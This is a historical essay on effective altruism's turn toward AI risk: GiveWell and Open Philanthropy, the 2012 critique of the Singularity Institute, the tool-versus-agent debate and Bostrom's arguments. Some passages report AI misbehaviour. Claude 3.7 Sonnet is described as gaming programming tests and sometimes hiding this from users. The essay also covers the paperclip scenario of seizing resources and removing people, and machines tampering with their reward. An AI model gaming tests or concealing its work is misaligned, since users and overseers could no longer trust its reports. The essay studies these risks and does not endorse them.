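# How effective altruism turned toward AI risk, 2012 to 2016

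## GiveWell, the Singularity Institute and the search for new causes

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good. The name came into wide use in 2013, when the movement's best-known advice was to donate to charities that hand out mosquito nets against malaria. Between 2012 and 2016 the movement also took up a very different cause, the danger that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with the wrong goals could do catastrophic harm. The clearest record of the change comes from one funder, Holden Karnofsky. He rejected the leading AI-risk charity in 2012, but by 2016 he led Open Philanthropy, which made AI risk a priority and gave that charity a grant.

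Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in New York in 2007 to tell donors which charities get results. Their standard was "proven, cost-effective, scalable", which in practice led them to mosquito nets, deworming pills and cash for people in very poor countries. The standard reflected a view that Karnofsky later described in his 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had thought that one person's reasoning is very unreliable by itself, and that good ideas come mostly from "feedback loops", in which people try something, see how it goes, adjust and try again. He believed that charities had poor feedback loops and that GiveWell would supply better ones.

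The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000, worked on a problem with hardly any feedback loops at all. Its argument went roughly like this:

1. People will probably manage, sooner or later, to build machines much more intelligent than themselves.
2. A machine like that would have enormous power over what happens next.
3. Intelligence does not bring good values with it. A very capable system could pursue almost any goal, including one that leaves no room for people.
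4. If the first such machine has the wrong goal, humanity could die out. If it has the right one (Yudkowsky's word was "friendly"), the benefits would be astronomical.
5. So somebody should work out how to build a friendly AI before anyone builds an unfriendly one.

According to Karnofsky's notes of a February 2011 interview with its staff, the Institute spent only about $500,000 a year, and $250,000 of the past year's income had come from one donor, the investor Peter Thiel. A main question in the Institute's theoretical work was how a machine could keep rewriting its own code without losing its original goal.

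The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his essay "Astronomical Waste" that if humanity survives to settle other parts of the universe, the people who could live there would vastly outnumber everyone alive now. He concluded that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should give priority to reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Karnofsky tried arguments like this on friends, and their general verdict was that the arguments "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly".

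### AI risk before the movement had a name

Karnofsky came across these ideas in 2007, the year GiveWell began, through people such as Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar, who later became the Institute's president. They belonged to a circle of readers and writers around two rationality blogs, Overcoming Bias and later Less Wrong. Karnofsky gave his first public verdict in *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short GiveWell blog post. He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. He still did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

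The comments under the post contain a better argument than the post itself. One reader asked whether anyone who values total welfare must prefer even a small reduction in existential risk to the best charity for people alive today. Karnofsky answered that, taken literally, this was true, but he saw "an enormous gulf" between that and the claim that existential-risk charities deserved the money. To him, the arguments he heard for these charities sounded as if they would be equally good regardless of the facts about the world, the plan or the people carrying it out.

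Nick Beckstead, then a philosophy student at Rutgers, replied with the example of voting. A vote in some swing states has about a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a US presidential election, and it can still be reasonable to cast it. An effort with the same chance of lowering existential risk by one percentage point would reduce that risk by an expected one in a billion, which Beckstead thought a lifetime of well-chosen donations could plausibly achieve. Karnofsky said he was bothered by the lack of an estimate he could trust for the Institute's chances, not by small odds. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure.

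With about seven billion people alive, Beckstead's one-in-a-billion reduction in existential risk would save an expected seven lives. A committed donor could probably save more than that with mosquito nets, so at those odds reducing existential risk is the better choice only if future generations count heavily.

Beckstead is also cited as evidence in a dispute about the movement's history. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, argues that AI and other existential risks were central from the beginning, whereas the usual account is that effective altruists started with poverty and drifted toward AI. She observed the movement online for four years without taking part, and analysed 4,836 documents by its organisations, leaders, funders and members. On her reading, the movement always had a public version about poverty, which won trust and recruits,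 and an inner version about existential risk, which its leaders cared about most.

Her biographical evidence is good. Toby Ord was writing with Bostrom by 2004. In 2007, while a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, he thought up Giving What We Can, whose members pledged a tenth of their income to fight poverty. Beckstead led the group's first American chapter and talked to the press about poverty while his research turned to existential risk. In 2012 William MacAskill, who launched Giving What We Can with Ord, wrote approvingly that newcomers start with poverty or animals and then "often are convinced by the arguments for existential risk mitigation".

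This shows that several founders cared about existential risk early, but not that the movement was about AI. Gleiberman herself traces the movement's origins to two organisations, including GiveWell, whose co-founder spent those years publicly telling donors that the Singularity Institute was a poor bet. Altruism was also not clearly the main interest of the people around the Institute. Karnofsky recalled in the Open Philanthropy essay that effective giving was rarely discussed on Less Wrong before mid-2010, which suggests two groups gradually coming together more than a single project with a public face.

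Gleiberman's definition of the movement also settles part of the question. She defines it as what its founders and leaders say it is, which leaves people who join to help the poor partly outside it. She grants that some deeply involved members still put poverty or animals first, and she does not question anyone's sincerity. She dates the leaders' more open endorsement of AI risk to about 2016 or 2017, so on her account the change was largely in how openly they spoke. That may be true of Ord or Beckstead, but it is not true of Karnofsky, who had published his doubts before he published his change of mind.

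### GiveWell Labs and the three criteria

GiveWell's rules excluded causes like AI risk. Its staff chose their fields in advance and disqualified charities outside them. They also had to recommend charities before knowing how much donors would give, so they could recommend only those able to use almost any amount. In September 2011 GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, an arm without either restriction. It would take up about 25% of GiveWell's research time and consider any opportunity in any sector. Donors had pledged at least $1 million for whatever the staff chose.

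Karnofsky (2011), in *Why GiveWell Labs?*, gave two motives. The first was that the choice of field might matter more than any other decision a donor makes, so it seemed dangerous to guess at a field and stick with it. The second was that GiveWell's influence came disproportionately from large donors, and people who gave more than $1 million a year generally wanted to fund whole projects, which the old method could not recommend.

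A month later, in *GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) set out what the new arm was looking for. Ideally a project would have both a high likelihood of success and "upside", the potential to go extremely well, for instance by producing knowledge that many others could use. Karnofsky would settle for one of the two. Handing out nets by established methods did not have much upside. He also wanted a project to have either clear ways to tell whether it was working or people whom the staff trusted, and he preferred projects that would not happen without GiveWell's money. The Singularity Institute had plenty of upside, but Karnofsky had told its staff that February that he was far from convinced by the team or the approach.

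The very large donors turned out to be Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who were giving away their fortune through a foundation called Good Ventures. In *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)*, Karnofsky (2013) described Tuna as an active partner in the research and Good Ventures as the first target for GiveWell's recommendations. By this time the staff were comparing whole causes instead of single charities, and they investigated them at three depths. A shallow investigation gave them a basic grasp of a problem, what anyone could do about it and who was already funding work on it. A medium one mapped the people, the funders and the main disputes. A deep one would probably include grants, made partly to learn. The staff had published ten shallow investigations and one medium one. The seven causes they named as candidates for a deep investigation included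 criminal justice reform, factory farming and malaria control, but not AI risk.

The staff began a shallow investigation of AI in January 2014. That year GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project, which separated from GiveWell in 2017 and is now called Coefficient Giving. Between 2013 and 2015 it chose its causes by three criteria: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others do) and tractability (how far money can help).

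In 2014, charities that handed out mosquito nets were working on a problem whose stakes were large and known, since malaria killed hundreds of thousands of people a year. The cause was not especially neglected, because big funders supported it, although Karnofsky had noticed gaps such as research on insecticide resistance. It was very tractable, because nets were cheap and trials had shown that they worked. The stakes of AI risk were everyone alive and, on Bostrom's view, everyone who might come after, multiplied by a probability that nobody could estimate precisely. The problem was almost entirely neglected. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the whole field spent $1.75 million in 2014. Nobody knew how far money could help.

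AI risk failed GiveWell's original standard because it had no proven programme to fund. Under the three criteria, very high scores on importance and neglectedness can make up for a doubtful score on tractability, but not for a zero, since funding work that cannot affect a problem does no good, however large the stakes. The staff did not multiply the scores. Karnofsky had written in 2011 that ranking projects by estimated good was a bad way to maximise the good actually done, and in 2013 he still wanted to use intuition as well.

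### How far members and money moved

The movement's members turned toward AI risk more slowly than the funder did. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, asked 813 people who identified as effective altruists which causes they supported, allowing any number of answers. The next year's survey reached 2,352 people, and .impact's summary, *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, reports which causes they called the top priority. In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, about 1,850 people rated each cause separately, so one person could give several causes the top rating.

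| Survey | What the figures count | Global poverty or health | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurford and colleagues, 2014 | Supporters, several causes allowed | 71% (579 people) | 41% (332 people) |
| .impact, 2015 | "Top priority" | 37% | 9.4% at most |
| Pedersen and Moss, 2024 | "Top priority" rating | 30% | 35% |

The fall from 41% in 2014 to under 10% in 2015 is due to a change in the question. The first figure is the share of respondents who approved of work on AI risk, and the second is the share who put it first. Donations showed a similar pattern. In the 2014 sample, 211 people had given to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute had been called since 2013. MIRI was still the fourth most popular charity in the sample.

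Nobody has a list of effective altruists to sample at random, so the survey teams posted links where they expected to find them. In 2014 the team used Less Wrong and Facebook groups, among other places, but GiveWell did not share the link. Of the respondents who came from Less Wrong, 45.5% supported work on existential risk, compared with 33.9% of those the team contacted personally. Hurford and colleagues mark this difference as statistically significant in a table but say in the text that it is not. If Less Wrong readers were over-represented, poverty's lead was probably larger than in the survey results. As a check, the team also wrote to 200 randomly chosen members of the main Facebook group, but only 28 answered, which was too few to support a conclusion.

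The rise of AI risk over the following decade was too large and steady for sampling alone to explain. Some of it came from members changing their main cause. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* reports that 42% of respondents had done so since joining, and that 57% of those, about a quarter of the whole sample, had moved away from global poverty. Departures may also have contributed, since people who quit in disappointment do not fill in the survey, and Gleiberman thinks many drifted away after 2018. Her division between core and periphery also has some support. Pedersen and Moss found that highly engaged members would give 38.9% of the movement's resources to causes concerned with the long-term future, compared with 29.7% for less engaged members, which is a real difference but hardly enough to describe two different movements.

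AI Impacts estimates that spending on AI safety grew from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. Nearly all of the 2014 spending was at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, but in 2016 more than 50 organisations had some AI safety programme. The totals cover only groups that set out to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and omit mainstream computer science that might have helped. Company spending is a rough guess based on $300,000 per researcher, so a researcher who moved from a charity to Google DeepMind raised the total without adding anyone to the field. Even in 2016 the field spent slightly less than the $6.77 million that respondents to the 2015 survey said they had given away in 2014.

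## The 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute and the replies

GiveWell Labs dropped the rules that had kept the Singularity Institute out of consideration, so people who followed GiveWell kept asking what it thought of the charity. On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky (2012) replied in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a long post on Less Wrong. He did not plan to recommend the Institute. He thought that its main argument was wrong, that its staff had not shown they were suited to the job, and that its work would probably either have no effect on the risk of human extinction or increase it.

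Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft of the critique and commented that its complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had never answered clearly in writing. Yudkowsky replied to the complaint about tool AI on 12 June, and by September Muehlhauser had answered the rest point by point.

### Could anyone build a friendly AI?

Karnofsky asked his readers to imagine that the Institute had built a machine far more intelligent than people and had a formal argument that the machine's goal was friendly, which a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked. He put the probability of disaster above 90% if the Institute then switched the machine on.

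Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for this figure. He quoted Wei Dai, a Less Wrong commenter, who compared the problem with cryptography. Cryptographers sometimes prove that a scheme is secure and later find a mistake in the proof, or find that their definition of "secure" left out a real attack. Karnofsky thought a proof of friendliness could fail in even more ways. The programmers might write down their values correctly, but the values themselves might turn out to be catastrophic. Or the machine might have a flawed model of the world, and nobody would notice until the machine had already changed a great deal. His doubts reflected a long-held belief that complex plans usually fail without feedback from earlier tests, and this plan allowed only one attempt.

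Muehlhauser agreed that the problem was hard, and added more ways to fail. But he thought not trying was worse, because an AI built without that effort would almost certainly be unfriendly. His logic is sound, because if research could raise the chance of a good outcome from almost nothing to 10%, it would be among the most valuable ever done. Karnofsky's objection counts against the Institute only if there is a safer way to build advanced AI, which is why so much of the argument came to depend on tool AI.

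Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know the 90% figure in advance. He argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and he saw no reason to assume that a hundred capable people would miss something. He also said he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. In his view, an AI that rewrites its own code needs a proof that its goal will stay the same, but most of the difficulty lies in choosing the right goal.

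They returned to the question in October 2013 with Muehlhauser, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Steinhardt pressed Yudkowsky on why statistical tests could not show that an AI is safe. Yudkowsky said he would gladly accept a 99.999% guarantee, but he doubted that testing could provide even 90%. A system might pass 10,000 trials in simulation and still fail in the real world, because the real world differs from the simulation. Karnofsky's worry about feedback was very close to this, but it led him to distrust the theory, while Yudkowsky concluded that more theory was needed.

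### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's alternative was an AI that gives advice and leaves the acting to people. His example was Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores them by distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called a program like this a tool and described its instructions in two steps:

1. Calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data.
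2. Show the user that action in an understandable form, with its likely effects and the other high-scoring options.

An agent shares the tool's first step, but its second step is to carry out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the two steps. A tool might misread a question and give a bad answer, but neither step instructs it to maximise anything in the world, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. He thought practically all software could run this way and expected the same of a general AI. People could then use a very intelligent tool to work out how to build a safe agent, which would make the Institute's early theories obsolete.

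He had developed the idea a year earlier in a phone call and a long email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the Institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) went further than the public debate in some respects. Karnofsky wrote out his "Google Maps AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a short program that goes through all possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and reports the best action. Tallinn pointed out that anyone could turn this into an agent by adding a loop that repeatedly runs the program to find the best next action and then takes it. His example was a loop that uses the program to choose what data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. He also expected that competing groups would try to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people.

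Karnofsky granted most of this. He agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, because a greedy owner could ask it for superweapons. But such an owner would not use research on friendliness, so Karnofsky thought the remedy was to stop reckless people from launching such systems, and the Institute was not working on that.

Yudkowsky first replied that no program can search through all possible actions. Even a route planner uses shortcuts to find a good route without checking every one, and harder problems need cleverer shortcuts. He said researchers needed about thirty years to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A planner that beats people at problems like that, he argued, must be able to do original research and write new programs, which makes it much less like Google Maps than it first sounds.

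The display is also a problem. If the tool reports that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people cannot tell from the sequence whether this is true, so they have to take the answer on faith. One natural fix is to have the tool choose whatever explanation gives the user the most accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky used an example from a Less Wrong commenter to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool answers that there is no way and that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

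This does not refute Karnofsky's proposal, because the tool he described just displays the result of its calculation and does not choose its report for its effect on the reader. But the plans people would most want from a superhuman planner are ones they could not have found themselves and often cannot check. Somebody then has to build a system that decides what to tell them, and Yudkowsky was right that this is hard for much the same reasons that friendliness is hard.

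In the comments, Karnofsky said that programmers had repeatedly built interfaces that let people understand what a program was doing. Yudkowsky brought up the winner of Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, which was a blend of 107 algorithms. Karnofsky guessed that its makers could still see why it recommended what it did. They also disagreed about whether most software works as a tool. Yudkowsky noted that a car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and that trading programs buy and sell in microseconds. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent.

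By 2016 Karnofsky had given up much of his position. In his Open Philanthropy essay, he attributed the change to deep learning and reinforcement learning. In deep learning, a program adjusts a huge number of internal values until its answers are good. Nobody writes the resulting method, and it is hard to read. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a reward, so it can become good at acting without listing options and their effects for a person to review. Karnofsky now thought that agents might be much easier to build than tools, and that it would be extremely hard to see how either worked. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

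One of his remarks to Tallinn looks especially mistaken in hindsight. He had said that superhuman programs mostly come from people writing the right algorithm, and gave chess as an example. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules.

### The dispute now that agents are common

West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum who had been right. One commenter thought both sides had been fairly wrong, since language models were far more general than people who predicted tools had expected but hardly behaved like agents. Another thought developers were clearly heading toward agents, and promised to admit being very wrong if the leading systems were "still basically autocomplete" five years later.

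Less than three years later, it was clear that Karnofsky's default picture was wrong as a forecast of what companies would build. In January 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* that he felt guilty about playing with his toddler when he had not first given an AI system a job to do. He wrote that his colleagues were working out how to manage "a fleet of minds". Anthropic sells agents, so its staff are hardly typical users, but its competitors were promoting agents too. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all doing so in 2025 because users wanted agents and investors were excited.

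He also seems to have been too confident that programs would have no reason to deceive people. The supplement describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem. Some users reported that it hid this from them. Nobody had asked it to cheat, but its training had rewarded cheating that went unnoticed.

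Tallinn's warning about the loop was accurate. A language model by itself only produces text, but a fairly simple program can carry out the commands in that text and feed the results back to the model, which makes the combination an agent. One commenter in West's thread noted that people on the internet did this quickly, without waiting for the companies.

Karnofsky's view that tools are safer has held up better than his forecast. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that safety concerns grow with autonomy because an agent can start new processes that human-set limits do not cover. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that makes and explains predictions but has no goals and few ways to act.

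One worry is that nobody will use such a system if agents are more capable. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) answers that the predictor can be one part of a larger system, in which another part runs searches and other tools under rules that people can audit. Karnofsky had similarly written in 2012 that a tool could collect data through a few simple actions that its makers had already judged safe. But the paper does not try to design a full agent of this kind, and Muehlhauser's seventh team could still build something else even if a safe design existed.

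The Institute was wrong about some things too. In an earlier essay, Yudkowsky argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. The first widely used chatbots could answer questions on almost any subject while showing little sign of goals, which is some evidence against his claim. Karnofsky was right that people could build very useful AI of this kind, but wrong to expect them to mostly stick to it.

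### Would there be a sudden jump?

Karnofsky also thought the Institute's scenario depended on too many things being true at once. One of them seemed to be a sudden jump from specialised programs to a machine that was better than people at everything. He thought it more likely that specialised programs would keep improving, and that by the time general AI was close, people would have much better ways to think about it. He had told Tallinn that the Institute's work was like trying to design Facebook before the computer existed. He also suspected that friendliness might come as part of intelligence, since programmers judged a program like Siri by how helpful it was. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the Institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would end up irrelevant, unimportant or meaningless.

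Muehlhauser replied that the case for research did not depend on a sudden jump in machine intelligence. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, and would not necessarily do what people wanted. Research could improve the odds, but it might take a long time, so it should start now. The change could also be fast without any jump in intelligence, because whoever wrote the right software could copy it onto billions of existing computers. He answered the concern about the theory becoming obsolete by saying that the Institute wanted to train experts on the whole problem, who could drop a line of research when it stopped being useful.

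This is a better argument than the one Karnofsky had criticised, but it made the Institute harder to judge. He pointed out that donors can judge a group with a narrow aim by its results, but mostly have to trust the people in a group with a very broad aim.

He later changed his mind about the problem itself, and by early 2015 he considered value alignment, or making a powerful AI pursue what people actually want, a real risk. His guess about programming practice was partly right, since companies train chatbots to be capable and helpful at the same time. Claude's cheating shows the weakness of relying on this, because training can reward a model for work that only looks helpful.

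### The organisation and its reforms

Donors had some reasons to hesitate before trusting the Institute's people. In 2009 the Institute lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's $541,080 budget. Its best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had not publicly endorsed its specific views, and Karnofsky had the impression that both men disagreed with those views. Its staff seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, but they had few impressive achievements to support this belief. They published little research and spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training.

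Karnofsky had suggested that the institute's researchers test their abilities by making something commercially useful, such as translation software. Tallinn had answered that this was like demanding that the cure for a terminal disease also be useful for something else. His reply is fair as a point about the ultimate goal, but it gives donors no way to judge whether the researchers are competent.

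Muehlhauser conceded that the Institute's arguments were often vague, that it lacked impressive endorsements (it had not tried very hard to get them), and that its leaders had often managed it badly. He also thought the staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. Two former employees had stolen the money, and the Institute had won judgments requiring them to repay all of it but had so far recovered only several thousand dollars. At least three staff members now checked the accounts regularly. He defended the blogging because a serious research team would need a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and the Institute had to find the donors and recruits first.

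In 2013, the year it became MIRI, the Institute turned to technical research. Muehlhauser explained why in the October 2013 conversation. He thought that nobody else would do the work, and that technical problems attracted more able people and more academic interest than strategy did. Other groups, including the new Center for Applied Rationality, had taken over the training and community-building. In a conversation recorded in January 2014, Yudkowsky said that the Institute no longer used the word "singularity" because it had taken on too many meanings (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014).

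Karnofsky still had doubts in that conversation. He asked whether MIRI should try to build a friendly AI itself or publish work for others to use, and Steinhardt was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that MIRI had improved its operations and addressed some of his criticisms, especially of its lack of focus. His 2012 post was probably only part of the reason, since Muehlhauser had started the reforms before it appeared.

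### Pascal's mugging and the wider cause

Many of the Institute's supporters told Karnofsky that its weaknesses did not matter much, because the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success made it a good investment. He called this argument a form of Pascal's mugging, a term Yudkowsky coined. In the original story, a stranger demands money and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the number is large enough, multiplying it by the probability that the threat is real seems to show that you should pay.

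Karnofsky had answered this in GiveWell posts in 2011. He argued that people should combine a rough estimate with what they already know about how much good charities usually do, rather than take it literally. Suppose that the value of charities varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates one charity's value at *X*, with a standard error that is also *X*. If the charities' values and the estimate's error both follow bell curves, Bayes's rule gives a best guess of *X* / (*X*² + 1). An estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, 10 to about 0.1, and 1,000 to about 0.001. If the uncertainty grows along with the estimate, then past a certain point a bigger estimate is a weaker reason to give.

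The conclusion depends heavily on assuming a bell curve, which makes enormous successes practically impossible. If a few projects do thousands of times more good than the rest, the discount should be much smaller.

The Institute's leaders also rejected the argument from tiny chances. They thought people should support the Institute only if they found both the organisation and its arguments strong, and they did not think the chances were tiny. Tallinn, for example, put the probability of dying in an AI disaster in double digits. Karnofsky and Muehlhauser still disagreed about what the Institute had to prove. Muehlhauser thought reducing existential risk should be the dominant concern of anyone who cares about humanity as a whole, and that the Institute could reduce AI risk in several ways more efficiently than other groups. Karnofsky rejected the first claim and compared the Institute with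 every charity that asks for donations.

In the same post, he still called reducing global catastrophic risks, especially those that could cause human extinction, "relatively high-potential" and said that GiveWell Labs would investigate it. He advised donors who were committed to existential risk to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could recommend grants later. He thought this would help the Institute's mission more than a donation would, because it would give the Institute a reason to improve. Muehlhauser replied that reforming the Institute was probably easier than starting again without its donors, staff and experience.

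When Muehlhauser and colleagues met in January 2014, they argued about how broad the cause should be. Karnofsky wanted to include disasters that most people would survive. He argued that rapid progress in living standards is recent and not fully understood, so any disaster of unprecedented size might end it permanently. Yudkowsky objected that a 90% chance of losing humanity's future is ninety times worse than a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but thought extinction was only a small part of the danger from bioterrorism or climate change, so the distinction made little practical difference. Yudkowsky did not dispute that, but his concern was AI, which he thought could change humanity's future through an event unlike anything happening at the time.

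## Superintelligence, the Puerto Rico conference and the first large grants programme

Karnofsky argued against the Singularity Institute in 2012 partly on the grounds that hardly anyone with relevant expertise had endorsed it. In his 2016 Open Philanthropy essay, he explained that he had assumed every important topic has a community of experts somewhere. If the experts on AI did not support the Institute, he reasoned, they probably had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to state them. His best guess at their counterargument was his own distinction between tools and agents, which friends in technical fields often found intuitive.

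This is a sensible way to treat most strange ideas. But experts may also keep quiet because they have never thought about a question, think it is too early to work on it, or worry about looking silly. In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and began to meet more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the Institute's concerns, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss them.

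### Neglect or justified confidence

When Open Philanthropy began its shallow investigation in January 2014, the staff already knew the arguments for worrying about AI. They mainly wanted to find out why computer scientists had engaged so little with those arguments. Between February and April they interviewed three senior researchers, listed in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015): Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Russell was worried because nobody knew how to write down a goal that would never lead a machine to an unacceptable decision. He said that training the machine with rewards did not avoid the problem, because somebody still had to define what earned the reward.

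The staff disagreed about how far to defer to the other researchers. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (June 2014), Karnofsky's colleague Alexander Berger ranked AI third among the catastrophic risks he would choose to work on, behind biosecurity and geoengineering. Most academic AI researchers did not seem to consider powerful autonomous agents a substantial risk, and Berger was inclined to defer to them. He stayed interested partly because he had seen no rigorous public assessment by credible researchers that supported their lack of concern. He thought such an assessment could be worth funding even if it found that they were right.

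Karnofsky added a note to Berger's post saying he found the cause considerably more promising. He wanted to know whether the inactivity came from "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or from neglect, and he guessed neglect. He also thought the stakes were large enough to justify work with "a relatively low probability of having impact". A relatively low probability is very different from the infinitesimal ones he had objected to two years earlier, when he called a similar-sounding argument Pascal's mugging.

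### Bostrom's book and its reception

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Its core argument goes roughly like this:

1. Once a machine can match people at most intellectual work, it may not take long to build one that is far better. Bostrom thought a fast or moderately fast transition more likely than a slow one, but he did not rule out a slow one.
2. The first such machine could gain so large a lead that nobody could stop it.
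3. The machine's goal could be almost anything. It might want nothing except to calculate the digits of pi, and a goal like that is much easier to program than human welfare.
4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and fewer threats. A machine that wants digits of pi therefore has a reason to take over as much matter as it can, and to remove anyone who might interfere.
5. People are a possible threat, and they are also made of useful atoms. Unless somebody takes special care over the first machine's goal, humanity could easily die out.

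The Institute had already argued for most of this. The argument depends heavily on the fourth step, which explains how a harmless goal becomes dangerous. In Bostrom's best-known example, the owners of a factory tell an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then large parts of the universe into paperclips. The AI might know that its owners would hate the result and still do it, because its goal is to make paperclips.

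Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release and found its message very similar to MIRI's, but clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. The book became a New York Times bestseller, with endorsements from Elon Musk and Bill Gates, BioEdge reported. By December, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), comments by Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had helped fill the media with talk of an existential threat.

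None of these three men was an AI researcher, so their support did little to answer Karnofsky's question. Russell's support was more relevant because he worked in the field. In a discussion of the book on Edge.org, titled "The Myth of AI", he gave a short technical version of the worry. Suppose an outcome depends on many variables and a machine's goal includes only some of them. A machine that optimises the goal will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so doesn't count against the goal. If people care about one of those others, they may, like King Midas, get exactly what they asked for and hate it.

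Most of the other contributors to the discussion were critics. GiveWell's staff considered their arguments representative of the case against worrying and found them largely unconvincing. The staff agreed with Russell that many critics were answering the wrong argument, one about machines becoming conscious and turning malicious.

The staff's own doubts are better than the ones they attribute to the critics. Narrow systems that analyse scientific papers might transform the world before anyone builds a general one. Useful tools might come before agents. A machine with a bad goal might tamper with its own reward signal and leave the world alone. Progress might be slow enough for people to adapt, as in chess, where programs took decades to go from matching a strong human player to beating everyone. The staff still favoured preparing, because the danger was plausible and the stakes were extremely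 large.

Karnofsky noticed that none of the AI researchers who criticised the book used anything like his tool-agent argument. The argument was therefore unlikely to be the reason the experts had been silent. This did not refute it, and it was still on his staff's list in August 2015.

### The conference in San Juan

Open Philanthropy paused its investigation when its staff heard that the Future of Life Institute, a new volunteer-run group under the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, was planning a conference on the subject. The conference, which Jaan Tallinn helped to pay for, took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organising committee included Russell, Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind.

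The caption to the group photograph names 79 people. Many were leading AI researchers, such as Mitchell, Dietterich, Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever. Others were economists or lawyers, including Google's general counsel, and some attendees had worried about AI for years. Going by the biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), at least 19 of the 79 worked for or had helped found MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute or Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt attended for Open Philanthropy.

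Only one of the five sessions, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was about superintelligence. The speakers were Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman. The other sessions were a general overview and discussions of jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI. The organisers kept journalists out, and nobody could share another person's talk or remarks without permission. These rules made it easier for researchers to be frank about a subject that many found embarrassing. They also mean that outsiders can check only the talks that speakers chose to post, as most did. Karnofsky relied partly on reports from people who had been there.

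The guests also contributed to a list of research priorities. In its published version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divide the technical work into four problems:

- **Verification:** proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets its requirements does not do something unwanted anyway. A robot vacuum cleaner with the goal of collecting as much dirt as possible will empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt again.
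- **Security:** preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control:** keeping people able to correct a system after it starts to run.

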